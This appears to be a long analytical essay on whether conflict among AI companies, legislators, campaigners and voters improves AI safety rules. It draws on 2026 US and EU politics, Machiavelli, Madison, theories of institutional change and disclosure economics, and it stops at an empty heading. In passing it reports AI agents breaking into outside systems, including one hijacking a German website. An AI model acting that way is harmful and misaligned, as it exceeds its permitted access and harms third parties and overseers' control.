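# Whether conflict among stakeholders improves AI safety rules

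## Who disagrees about AI safety rules, and what would count as a better rule

An AI safety rule is a law, regulation, code or company policy meant to limit serious harm from AI systems, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks with no human directing it. Most of these rules apply to frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models. The list usually includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. By December 2026, the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI safety statute. Several states had passed their own, the European Union had its AI Act, and the companies worked under safety policies they had written themselves.

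Hardly anyone is content with the current AI safety rules. Developers, politicians, employees, campaigners and voters want different rules, and many of them lobby, vote, sue, publish, fund candidates or resign to get them. Conflict here means this open contest over the rules. Two people who give a pollster different answers disagree, but they are not in conflict until one of them acts on it. Judging whether conflict produces better rules than quiet agreement would requires knowing who is fighting over what, and what "better" means.

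### The parties

AI companies disagree with one another about regulation. In June 2026 OpenAI wanted only federal regulation, while Anthropic backed the stricter laws of states such as New York and California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). OpenAI's position changed in September, when Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national rules and endorsed four California bills (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026). He admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before. OpenAI had lobbied against some of the four, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*.

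Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg slams OpenAI- Anthropic over 'centralisation' of AI power* summarises an interview in which Meta's chief executive complained that talk at rival labs was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and others signed a letter against early limits on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that he did not want to ban such models but did want safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI signed the letter. The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans* listed it among the absentees, but Lehane later wrote that it had signed. *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported that by mid-September the heads of these companies also disagreed in public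 about whether to slow AI development at all.

The rival camps finance super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First, which favours stricter rules and receives money from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million on the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, spent at least $54 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave Leading the Future $25 million and planned to give another $25 million, but backed out after OpenAI employees protested. Anthropic also faced internal dissent when the researcher Jacob Coxon quit and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

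A legislator's party is a poor guide to their position on AI rules. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a joint draft of a Great American AI Act, which would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. Ted Lieu and the other co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission replied that it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Republicans also disagree with one another. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would override state laws only where they conflict with it, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*, while Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, opposes any broad override of state law by federal law.

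The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and a Digital Omnibus to loosen it in 2025. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) contrasts the complaint by Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, that the package would let unsafe systems loose in the EU with Vice President JD Vance's dismissal of "hand-wringing about safety". The package took effect in July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review) and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

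Unions and consumer groups such as the AFL-CIO and Public Citizen objected to the American draft's preemption clause, while two software trade associations supported the draft. Safety advocates disagree about whether to pursue policy at all. Some have given up on it because they expect AI to start building its own successors before any legislature acts. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, call that defeatist and premature.

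Voters want more regulation, but it is unclear from the polls which kind they want. In an Annenberg survey that Hendrix cites, 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. Gallup found in September 2025 that 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). These questions don't cover whether the federal government or California should write the rules, or who should audit whom. Election results are just as hard to interpret. Forty-one of the 48 candidates backed by Leading the Future won, compared with ten of Public First's 17, but many of the 41 ran in safe seats, and much of the public anger was about data centres rather than AI models.

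### What they dispute

Positions on whether AI safety rules should bind range from voluntary promises to prohibition. The Trump administration has mostly preferred industry-led safeguards. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* is a little firmer. It would require developers to disclose how they handle safety and have courts apply ordinary liability law to any harm, but it would not regulate how models are built. Lehane wants mandatory requirements. At the far end, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

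The American argument over who writes the rules is mainly about whether federal law should be a floor, which lets states keep stricter laws, or a ceiling, which does not. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a December exchange that included most of the positions. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), asked for one standard across all 50 states, saying small firms cannot afford to track every state's laws. Fiefia wanted states free to experiment, with the federal government handling catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them.

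Stakeholders also disagree about what evidence should trigger a constraint. The main House bill on frontier safety, the FRONTIER Act, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The June draft also used annual revenue above $500 million. Both measures are easy to check before any harm occurs, but they are only proxies for danger. Lehane would tie duties to what a model can do, which is a more direct measure of danger but requires someone to test the model and make a judgement. Liability law applies only after actual harm, which removes the need for a forecast but may be too late. The June draft did define the harm it addressed as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, through routes such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack or autonomous action by a model.

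The dispute over checking compliance looks like the easiest of these to settle. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, named disclosure and third-party auditing as measures that both the large developers and the safety advocates already support. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* reported that Nathan Calvin of the safety group Encode said he was pleasantly surprised when OpenAI endorsed mandatory audits in Illinois. With the principle agreed, the dispute is now mostly about the details. On the December panel, Fiefia worried about companies choosing and paying their own auditors, Schruers asked what an audit would measure, and Butler doubted that existing agencies had the expertise to oversee the audits.

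### The kinds of rule in existence

Company policies are the loosest kind of AI safety rule. OpenAI's preparedness framework, for example, commits the company to slow or stop work on systems that it cannot make safe enough. OpenAI wrote the framework, can rewrite it, and decides whether the company has complied.

A voluntary accord, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, has multiple signatories, and those who break it face some public embarrassment but no penalty. A code of practice sits between an accord and a law. Signing the EU's code for general-purpose AI is optional, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they meet their binding duties under the AI Act.

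Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, compares four state statutes that differ considerably in what they require. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, and Connecticut's law covers only internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection. Under the California law, developers still write their own frameworks, so much of the substance remains company policy.

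### Six tests of a better rule

People who call a rule better may have any of several things in mind.

- Protection against the harm: the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.
- Enforceability: the June draft carried fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported.
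- Information produced: OpenAI officials knew for weeks that its agents had hijacked a German website and kept quiet about it, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*; a reporting duty would shorten such silences.
- Durability: the June draft's audit duties would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them.
- Ease of revision: a computing threshold fixed in a statute goes stale once developers can train dangerous models with less.
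- Cost: the CCIA's chief economist estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

About $561 billion of that last figure is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it can't be used as the cost of any one safety rule.

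The six criteria are not equally important. Enforceability, information, durability and ease of revision matter mainly because they help a rule protect people, now or later, and everyone bears the cost of that protection. But people don't agree on how much cost a given amount of protection justifies. Someone who expects runaway AI soon will accept expenses that seem absurd to someone who expects AI to be an ordinary technology.

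The tests can also conflict, as the FRONTIER Act shows. The July text barred states from adding "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan released an outline of a stricter version that would let more protective state laws stand, widen incident reporting, and add audits for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that help build their successors. The new version is plainly better on protection and information. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte, the bill's Republican co-author, had not signed on to the changes. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats in the new Congress, short of the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster, and the president can veto the bill.

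A bill protects people only if it becomes law. Suppose, for illustration, that the compromise text has a 60% chance of passing and the strict text has a 20% chance. The strict text is then the better choice only if it would protect people more than three times as well. This ignores the chance that a weak law now would make a strong one easier or harder to pass later. California has faced a version of this choice. Its governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed the narrower transparency act a year later.

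### Three claims that people run together

"Conflict improves AI safety rules" contains at least three claims. The first is that conflict changes the rules. The second is that the new rules do better on the six tests than the old ones. The third is that the new rules are better than those that would have existed without the conflict. A person can accept any of these claims and reject the next.

The causal claim is hard to establish. Rivals and campaigners had pressed for binding rules for months when OpenAI changed its position in September, but Lehane attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities. The announcement also followed several incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems. Any or all of these may have influenced the company. Its change of position also had little effect on the rules it endorsed, because the California legislature had already passed all four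 bills, and the governor signed two of them on the day of the announcement.

The counterfactual is a bigger problem, because "without the conflict" can mean several things: the parties might hold the same views but settle in private, the weaker side might never organise, or everyone might have agreed from the start. If Liccardo is right that developers and safety advocates both favour audits and disclosure, private talks could perhaps have produced those measures, and the benefit of open conflict is only what it added, minus any delay it caused. That agreement may itself have come from earlier conflicts, though. The federal floor is more likely to have required open conflict, since the industry's trade group had been asking for a single national standard.

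### The classical argument

The idea that conflict improves laws is about five hundred years old. Machiavelli, in *Discourses on the first Ten (Books) of Titus Livius*, defended the quarrels between Rome's common people and its Senate against writers who thought that only luck and good armies had saved such a turbulent city. He replied, in Standard Ebooks' English version of *That the dissensions between the senate and commons of Rome*, that every republic contains a party of the people and a party of the nobles, and that all laws favourable to freedom come from the conflict between them. He argued that good conduct comes from good training, good training from good laws, and good laws from the tumults that critics deplore.

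Machiavelli offers some evidence. Over more than three hundred years, the tumults caused no more than eight or ten exiles and very few deaths, and they led to the creation of the tribunes, magistrates who guarded the people's liberty. The nobles gave way, he explains, because Rome needed soldiers and the commons could refuse to enrol. When popular fears were groundless, a trusted speaker could talk the crowd out of them at a public meeting. In his account, then, conflict worked when the weaker side had something the stronger side needed, mistaken claims were corrected, and hardly anyone died. His period also stops at the Gracchi, the reforming tribunes whose murders began a century of political bloodshed. He argues for the first two of the three claims far better than for the last, because he has no Rome without tumults to use as a comparison.

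James Madison applied this idea to constitutional design in *The Federalist 51* (1788), which defended the proposed American constitution. He argued that officials will not restrain themselves out of virtue, so a constitution should set them against one another: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." (Alexander Hamilton also claimed the essay, but the internal evidence favours Madison.) Officials in each branch would need both a personal motive to resist the other branches and the constitutional means to do it. He thought the legislature was naturally the strongest branch and should therefore be divided. He counted the split between state and federal governments as a further safeguard, because each would control the other. Fiefia's case against broad preemption is a distant descendant of that argument.

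Madison did not think conflict was good in itself. Three months earlier, in *The Federalist 10* (1787), he had described the public good as "disregarded in the conflicts of rival parties". He defined a faction as a group, whether a majority or a minority, united by a shared passion or interest opposed to the rights of others or the lasting interests of the community. He observed that nobody should judge his own cause, yet legislators do so constantly, and the most powerful faction usually wins. Lehane concedes much the same about AI, writing that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules".

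Madison thought the causes of faction could not be removed, so he looked for ways to control its effects. Voters can defeat a minority faction at the polls, though it may still "clog the administration". He relied on the size of the republic to check a majority faction, because a large republic holds so many different interests that an unjust majority will struggle to form and act together. That remedy works only if those interests differ. The two funding networks that fought over the 2026 midterms opposed each other on regulation, but both promote AI and draw largely on technology money.

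## How contested institutions change

Machiavelli and Madison wrote mostly about how rival parties make laws, but much of the conflict over AI concerns rules that already exist, such as company policies, state statutes and general laws written without AI in mind. In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), Mahoney and Thelen explain how such rules can change while people continue to fight over them. They define an institution as a fairly lasting set of rules, norms or procedures, formal or informal, that structures behaviour. This definition covers Congress, property law and arguably a company's safety policy.

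The political scientists Mahoney and Thelen argue that scholars in their field could explain why institutions last, but usually attributed change to outside shocks. Some scholars treated institutions as scripts so familiar that nobody questions them. Others treated them as equilibria, in which each party's behaviour is the best response to everyone else's, so nobody gains by changing first. On either view, an institution has no internal source of change. People who explain each new AI rule by the latest security incident reason in much the same way. Mahoney and Thelen accept that shocks matter, but want to explain the change that builds up between them.

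### Why rules don't stay put

In one account of institutional change, rules distribute resources, and almost never equally. A duty to undergo safety audits costs developers money, creates work for auditors and favours companies that can absorb the expense. Parties with different resources therefore want different rules. Sometimes one side is strong enough to dictate them. Otherwise the result may be a rule nobody intended, or an ambiguous compromise in which the parties agree on a measure but not on its purpose. The apparent agreement on AI audits could be such a compromise if developers want a certificate that reassures customers and safety groups want grounds for stopping a release.

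Those who lose the fight over a rule remain after it is adopted, so the rule lasts only while its supporters keep mobilising for it. Mahoney and Thelen cite Dan Slater's study of Suharto's long-lived regime in Indonesia, which survived because he kept building new coalitions behind it. The same manoeuvres weakened the coercive bodies that might have saved it later.

Changes outside an institution can shift the balance of power within it, but the institution can also shift that balance itself by dividing the people who benefit or by treating the losers so badly that they organise. A party that is weak in one institution may also be strong in another. For example, OpenAI's employees have no formal say over the political donations of its president, Greg Brockman, but they are hard to replace, and he dropped his second planned gift to Leading the Future after they protested.

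So far this is a fairly standard account of politics as a struggle over resources. What Mahoney and Thelen add is their attention to the gap between a rule and its application. They give several reasons why the gap never closes:

- No text covers every situation. A law that makes a developer describe how it handles catastrophic risk leaves someone to decide how much description is enough.
- Drafters cannot foresee how later generations will use their work. Franklin Roosevelt financed Social Security through workers' contributions partly to stop populists from expanding it recklessly, and decades later the same feature protected the programme from conservatives who wanted to cut it.
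- Rules depend on unstated understandings, and someone can obey the letter while ignoring them.
- The people who enforce a rule are often not the people who wrote it.

The gap between a rule and how officials apply it also makes it hard to say who wins and loses. A developer can't know whether it gains from an audit law until it knows how strictly officials will apply it, and its position may change as it finds out.

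### Four modes and the conditions for each

Mahoney and Thelen distinguish four modes of change, including displacement and layering. Displacement replaces old rules with new ones. It can be sudden, as in a revolution, or slow, as when market institutions in China competed with state-run ones and gradually drew people away from them. Layering adds new rules on top of or beside the old ones. For example, a school voucher scheme leaves neighbourhood schools in place but may eventually undermine the way communities pay for them.

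Drift and conversion both change how an institution works without changing its written rules. In drift, circumstances change and nobody updates the rule, so its effect changes. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party, for example, stayed dominant partly by declining to move parliamentary seats to the cities as the population moved there. In conversion, people deliberately put an existing rule or organisation to a new use, as when new leaders turned the YMCA from a mainly religious mission into a broad community organisation.

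Which mode is likely depends on two conditions. One is whether defenders of the existing rule have strong or weak veto possibilities, meaning the power to block change. The other is how much discretion people have in interpreting and enforcing the rule. Mahoney and Thelen combine the two into a grid, adapted from the political scientist Jacob Hacker:

- With strong vetoes and low discretion, expect layering.
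- With strong vetoes and high discretion, expect drift.
- With weak vetoes and low discretion, expect displacement.
- With weak vetoes and high discretion, expect conversion.

The theory is that a defender with a strong veto can protect both the old text and the established way of applying it, so challengers have to add new rules beside the old ones. European Social Democrats stopped conservatives from dismantling public pensions but couldn't stop them from adding voluntary private schemes. A veto also does little to prevent drift, because it blocks action, and a rule drifts when its supporters fail to act.

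Discretion matters because conversion requires wording that can be read in more than one way. The American constitution gives Congress power to regulate commerce among the states, and reformers used that clause to support labour rights in the 1930s and civil rights laws in the 1960s. Loose enforcement also makes drift easier. Workplace safety in the United States has varied greatly between presidencies under the same statute, depending on how vigorously the responsible agency enforced it.

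### Who does the changing

Each mode of change also has a typical agent. Mahoney and Thelen classify agents by whether they want to preserve the institution and whether they follow its rules.

Insurrectionaries openly fight an institution and reject its rules, aiming to replace it outright, which is called displacement. Subversives also want to replace the institution, but they obey its rules and hide how much change they want. They add new arrangements alongside the old ones, at the edges of the institution, which usually produces layering. Tulia Falleti's study of Brazil describes health activists who worked inside the military regime's system and built up local services on quite different principles. After democracy returned, those services became the basis of a universal health system.

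Symbionts benefit from an institution that they did not create. Parasitic symbionts want the institution to survive but violate its purpose, and they are associated with drift. In Kenya, according to Ato Onoma, fraudsters sold fake land documents to people who trusted such documents, and politicians let them continue until land documents lost much of their value. An AI developer that relied on public trust in safety frameworks while ignoring its own would be a parasitic symbiont. Mutualistic symbionts break the letter of a rule to serve its spirit, which generally strengthens the institution.

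Opportunists have no settled view on whether the institution should survive. They usually use it as it is, which helps its defenders. When they change it, they tend to do so by conversion. They will also join an insurrection once they believe it will succeed. OpenAI endorsed four California bills after the legislature had already passed them. That timing fits opportunism, but it also fits Lehane's explanation that AI capabilities had just jumped. These labels describe roles in a particular dispute, and a company's role can differ from one dispute to another.

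Subversives make the scheme harder to apply to current events because they succeed by looking like supporters. An observer in 2026 who sees a company back a modest safety law can't easily tell whether the company sincerely supports the law or hopes to replace it later.

### The House of Lords and the equal-employment commission

Britain's Labour Party, founded in 1900, wanted to abolish the House of Lords, a chamber of aristocrats that excluded nearly everyone Labour represented. Labour never did, despite several chances. A Liberal government cut the chamber's powers in 1911. In 1958 a Conservative government added life peers, whose children do not inherit their titles. Around 2000 a Labour government removed most of the hereditary members. By 2006 the chamber had become a significant defender of civil liberties.

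Life peerages are clearly a case of layering, while the removal of hereditary peers looks more like partial displacement. Mahoney and Thelen use the history to show that small changes add up, but they don't test the grid on it. Someone who cares about civil liberties may think the rules improved, but a person who wanted the House of Lords abolished in 1900 would notice that a century of reform had made an unelected chamber respectable enough to keep. AI disclosure laws could have a similar effect on companies' own safety policies by giving them legal standing.

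The American example, which Mahoney and Thelen take from Robert Lieberman, is closer to the situation of AI safety advocates who have had to accept a weak law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to address workplace discrimination. Congress fought over the provision and nearly dropped it, and the version it passed was weak more or less by design. But the commission's officials worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, and the courts interpreted the law broadly. This produced one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

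All of this depended on officials who wanted a stronger law, outside groups willing to work with them, and judges who agreed. The opposite happened in France. In the early 1980s a Socialist government passed the Auroux laws to strengthen trade unions in the workplace, but employers used ambiguities in the text to set up company-specific bodies that competed with the unions, and the unions ended up weaker. Chris Howell traced the ambiguities to the mixed coalition that had passed the laws. Both sides can use a vague compromise later, and the side that uses it better may not be the one the drafters meant to help.

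The commission's history also fits the grid less well than a leading example should. It changed by conversion, which should require weak veto possibilities, yet its opponents had been strong enough to cripple it in Congress. Apparently they could block statutory text but not the decisions of agencies and judges. Capoccia, in *When do institutions “bite”?*, cites later work by Hacker, Paul Pierson and Thelen herself, which suggests that courts and agencies may especially attract the losing side when powerful veto players make the text hard to change. If so, strong vetoes can encourage conversion, as long as they don't extend to enforcement.

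### The grid applied to AI rules

The table below applies the grid to four AI cases that later sections describe in detail. "Vetoes" means the power to protect whatever rule, or absence of rule, existed before.

| Case | Vetoes | Discretion | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's transparency act | Strong | High | Drift | Layering |
| Colorado's repealed AI Act | Weak | High | Conversion | Displacement |
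| Anthropic's revised safety policy | Weak | High | Conversion | Displacement |
| Federal inaction | Strong | High | Drift | Drift |

The predictions about vetoes fit the cases well. Where defenders could block change, challengers added a rule or the old rules drifted, and where defenders could not block it, someone changed the text. The predictions about discretion are right in only one of four cases.

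California's act is a case of layering because it adds to the companies' own safety frameworks, and SB 1047 would have been one too. The governor's veto of SB 1047 the year before is good evidence that opponents of binding rules had a strong position. The veto also shows that a veto player can block layering, a possibility that Mahoney and Thelen allow for but don't include in their grid. The conflict in California determined how extensive the added rules would be, which the grid doesn't predict.

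The grid predicts drift here because the companies' frameworks left a great deal of discretion. But that discretion belonged to the companies. Campaigners who wanted stricter rules had no part in interpreting the frameworks, so they could not do what the civil rights groups had done with the commission. Their only option was to add a law. The grid would probably work better if it accounted for who holds the discretion as well as how much there is.

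The same consideration helps explain why Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 instead of reinterpreting it, dropping a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A company that writes, interprets and enforces its own rule can publish new wording, so it has little need to stretch the old. A policy that its author can replace at will is barely an institution by Mahoney and Thelen's definition, and their theory may not be meant for it.

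Colorado's AI Act required developers to use "reasonable care", which left plenty of room for interpretation. Its opponents could have tried to influence how regulators and courts interpreted the phrase, but that takes years, and opponents with enough votes for repeal don't need to wait. The weak veto in this row is partly inferred from the repeal itself, so the framework's apparent success is circular. The federal case is sounder because the Senate's 60-vote threshold and the president's veto are both visible in advance. Congress has not updated general federal laws even as AI models have become able to do much more. Even here, the term "drift" fits only loosely, because it strictly requires an old rule that is losing its effect, and some AI risks were never covered by a federal rule.

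Four cases can't establish much. *Testing Rational Choice Theories of Institutional Change*, a critique of a quantitative study of Maasai herders in Kenya, warns that testing one theory alone cannot show that it is better than its rivals. That warning applies here because an observer who knew only that text is hard to change when opponents have vetoes would have done about as well as the grid.

### How institutions resist

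Mahoney and Thelen try to explain what form institutional change takes. Their theory doesn't imply that a new rule will protect people better, cost less or last longer than the old one. Layering, the addition of new rules alongside existing ones, describes life peerages, private pensions and school vouchers equally well, though hardly anyone approves of all three. The theory therefore supports the claim that conflict changes AI rules, but leaves open whether it improves them.

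Capoccia argues that the theory makes even the first claim look too easy. He thinks Mahoney and Thelen treat institutions as too plastic, always open to reinterpretation by people with enough patience, and so understate how much existing institutions restrain their challengers. He points out that losers don't disappear in nearly all politics, so this can't explain why some institutions change and others don't. He proposes two things that strengthen the defenders.

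One is the entrenchment of categories. When many connected laws use the same categories, the public comes to use them too, and judges and officials protect their reputations by going along. Capoccia's example is postwar Germany, where the constitution, statutes and court decisions all separate legitimate politics from activity that threatens the "liberal-democratic fundamental order". The distinction runs through the law on parties, free expression, assembly and public employment, and it has survived heated controversy. In 2001 the government asked the Constitutional Court to ban a far-right party. The case collapsed because the state had so many informers in the party, but the rules and their usual interpretation remained, and a new request to ban the party followed.

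Incumbents can also weaken or block reform by controlling its timing. If public anger forces reform onto the agenda but incumbents decide when to act, they can express sympathy, set up a committee, wait until people lose interest, and then adopt something cosmetic or nothing at all. Capoccia illustrates this with Pepper Culpepper's research into corporate governance. French governments responded to scandals over executive pay in the 2000s by repeatedly handing the matter to industry committees, and no substantial mandatory limits followed. In the mid-1990s, while the press was paying attention, the Dutch government called for reducing the protection of large shareholders. Talks with managers' associations took two years and produced a compromise close to the industry's position. By then the attention had faded, and lobbying defeated even the compromise.

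AI rules are probably weak on the first defence, because terms such as "frontier developer" are only a few years old and courts and the public have had little time to get used to them. Mahoney and Thelen's account of rules as malleable therefore fits AI better than it fits German constitutional law, at least for now. If Congress and several states adopt the same computing threshold, it will become harder to argue for a law based on something else, such as what a model can do.

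Timing is a more immediate concern. As in Culpepper's cases, AI safety is technical, interest in it rises after incidents, and legislators depend on industry expertise. Advocates who win a promise of reform during a scandal have gained little until the rules are written and have a starting date. Even then the date can change, as it did when the EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems.

### Whether better rules survive

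In an older and more hopeful view of institutional change, people try many rules and the better ones survive. Kingston and Caballero (2008) survey several versions in *Comparing Theories of Institutional Change*. In Armen Alchian's version, firms that happen to organise themselves efficiently make profits, survive and attract imitators, while the rest fail. Oliver Williamson assumes a similar process in his transaction cost economics when he predicts that firms will end up with the arrangements that best suit their transactions. Thorstein Veblen believed that selection worked on habits of thought, while Friedrich Hayek believed that it worked on whole societies, because groups with more successful rules displaced other groups.

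If any of these applied to AI, disagreement would be useful almost automatically, because it would supply rules for selection to act on. Kingston and Caballero question how far the idea extends. They find it plausible for contracts in an industry with many competing firms, less so where competition is imperfect, and inappropriate for deliberately designed rules such as a constitution. They think Hayek's version is implausible in many settings, except perhaps over the very long run. His argument implies that England's common law should have spread across Europe, but it never did. Several different rules may also be stable once everyone expects them, so which one survives may be a matter of luck.

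The stronger side can decide how a contested institution changes. Jack Knight's *Institutions and Social Conflict* (1993) explains institutions as by-products of conflict over who gets what in societies where power is unequal. As Kingston and Caballero describe it, people bargain over which rule to follow in each dealing, those with more bargaining power get their way more often, and their preferred rule eventually becomes the general convention. This can happen without a legislature. Terry Moe similarly objected to theories that treat political institutions as voluntary cooperation for everyone's benefit. In *Power and Political Institutions*, he argued that institutions can be good for some people and bad for others, depending on who can impose their will.

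Knight (1992), in *The Primary Importance of Distributional Conflict*, also insists that an institution's benefits do not explain it without a mechanism that connects them to its origin. A safety audit that protects the public may not exist for that reason. Large developers might have accepted it because smaller rivals could not afford it. Mahoney and Thelen share most of this outlook, but Knight expects ambiguity to decline as rules become formal and settled, while they expect people to exploit it indefinitely.

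Evolutionary theory can explain how institutions change without assuming that the best rules win. Lewis and Steinmo (2012) describe gradual institutional change as variation, selection and replication, with human ideas constantly generating the variation. Farrell and Shalizi argue in *Evolutionary Theory and the Dynamics of Institutional Change* that a variant succeeds according to whatever principle does the selecting, which may be morally terrible. Their example is the rule in much of the American South after the Civil War that Black people had to step off the pavement for white people. The rule made nobody more productive, but it persisted because those who broke it risked organised violence.

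Farrell and Shalizi's account contains one good argument for disagreement. People who understand the world differently will read the same institution differently, and will more often depart from what others expect of them. Those departures make change possible. In the mathematical models that Farrell and Shalizi borrow, mostly from biology, the typical time a population needs to move from one state to another grows exponentially with V/ε, where V is the difficulty of the easiest route and ε reflects how often and how far individuals deviate. Ignoring constants, if a move takes 100 periods at a given ε, halving ε raises the wait to 100 squared, or 10,000. Farrell and Shalizi concede that they can't be precise about institutions without a full model of them. Still, if the relationship is even roughly right, a society in which everyone agrees could keep a bad rule for a very long time.

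The four state AI statutes already differ considerably, as do the companies' own policies, but nothing reliably selects for the safer rules.

Markets might select better safety rules, but there are only a few frontier developers, and their customers mostly pay for capability. Much of the harm from a catastrophe would also fall on people who never bought the product. Investors and customers may punish a company for an embarrassing incident, which puts some pressure on it to be safer, but they may also punish it for being slow. Legislatures copy one another, but they may simply copy whatever passed elsewhere with little opposition. Courts might also select better rules. The economist John R. Commons called their choice among rules "artificial selection" because judges, unlike nature, choose deliberately. However, judges can rule only on the disputes that reach them, and disputes over the worst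 AI harms would arrive too late to prevent them.

Farrell and Shalizi note that when variants differ little in their measured success, selection can do very little to improve the average. Disasters would certainly reveal which rules had failed, but they are rare. Two states with very different AI laws may both go ten years without a catastrophe, and an observer would learn almost nothing about which law was better. Waiting for the weaker law to fail is also unacceptable if the failure could kill many people, some of them in the state with the stronger law.

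The remaining option is to compare the rules deliberately. Regulators would need to collect reports of near misses and smaller incidents in a common form, have auditors check the companies' accounts of them, and see whether developers do better under one set of rules than another. This is difficult because the same few companies operate in every state and will often follow the strictest rule everywhere, which leaves no comparison group. Someone with the power to change the rules would also have to act on the results, despite the resistance that Capoccia describes. A federal ceiling that came first would remove much of the variation among state rules before anyone had learned from it.

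## How opposed parties bring out information

Regulators can't compare AI safety rules, or write good ones, without facts that a few companies hold. Frontier developers have their training records, internal test results and logs of what their AI agents have done. Legislators have what developers choose to publish and what campaigners tell them, and campaigners have rarely seen much more. One argument for conflict is that rivals will expose what the others would rather hide. Economists have worked out fairly precisely when that happens. It depends largely on whether the parties can prove their claims and whether they want different decisions.

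### Evidence that a party can prove or withhold

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the conventional belief that competition between interested parties brings out everything relevant. They assumed that parties can withhold evidence but can't fake it, and found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is sophisticated, knows which facts matter and knows what the parties want.

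Suppose a test scores a model's dangerous capabilities from 0 to 10. The developer can prove its model's score or say nothing, and it always wants the regulator to think the score is low. A sophisticated regulator treats silence as a 10, so even a developer with a 9 gains by proving its score. Only a developer with a 10 has nothing to gain from disclosure, so the regulator learns every score without help from a rival.

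A naive regulator might take silence to mean an average score of 5. Developers with scores below 5 will then publish them, and the rest will say nothing and be treated as average. Hearing from more parties won't help if they all want the score to look low. But if a safety group has the same test results and wants the score to look high, it will publish any score above 5 and the developer will publish any score below 5, so even the naive regulator learns the true score. Milgrom and Roberts' condition is that the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, meaning that whatever mistake the decision-maker is about to make, someone who can prove it wrong wants to do so.

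Unlike the safety group in this example, safety groups in most AI disputes don't have the test results, which is the main obstacle to applying the theorem.

### Claims that nobody can check

Much of what people tell legislators about AI, such as an estimate of what an audit law will cost, can't be proved at the time. Krishna and Morgan (2001) studied such advice in *A model of expertise*. The experts in their model know the truth but can say anything, and each wants to move the decision in a particular direction.

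A single biased expert can convey little. Suppose the cost of an audit law lies between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and a trade association that knows the cost wants the legislature to act as if it were 10 points higher. The legislature will distrust any exact figure. The association can credibly convey only whether the cost is above or below 30, and the legislature will then act on the midpoint of that range, which is 65 or 15. If the true cost is 30, the association would like the legislature to act on 40. Both 65 and 15 are 25 points from 40, so the association is indifferent between the two messages. It prefers to say "below" at any lower cost and "above" at any higher cost, so the legislature can believe either message.

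Krishna and Morgan asked whether adding a second expert helps when the two speak in turn. They found that consulting both never helps if they are biased in the same direction. Roughly, a second trade association has no motive to expose an exaggeration that suits it too. If the experts have opposite biases, consulting both always helps, although a single statement from each still leaves some information hidden. A longer debate that allows rebuttal makes full disclosure possible.

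This result suggests that opposed parties bring out more information at a legislative hearing only if they are opposed on the particular fact in dispute. OpenAI and Meta disagree publicly about open-weight models and the pace of AI development, but if both want audits to look expensive, a committee that hears from both about the cost of audits may learn no more than it would from one.

### Why two advocates can search harder than one investigator

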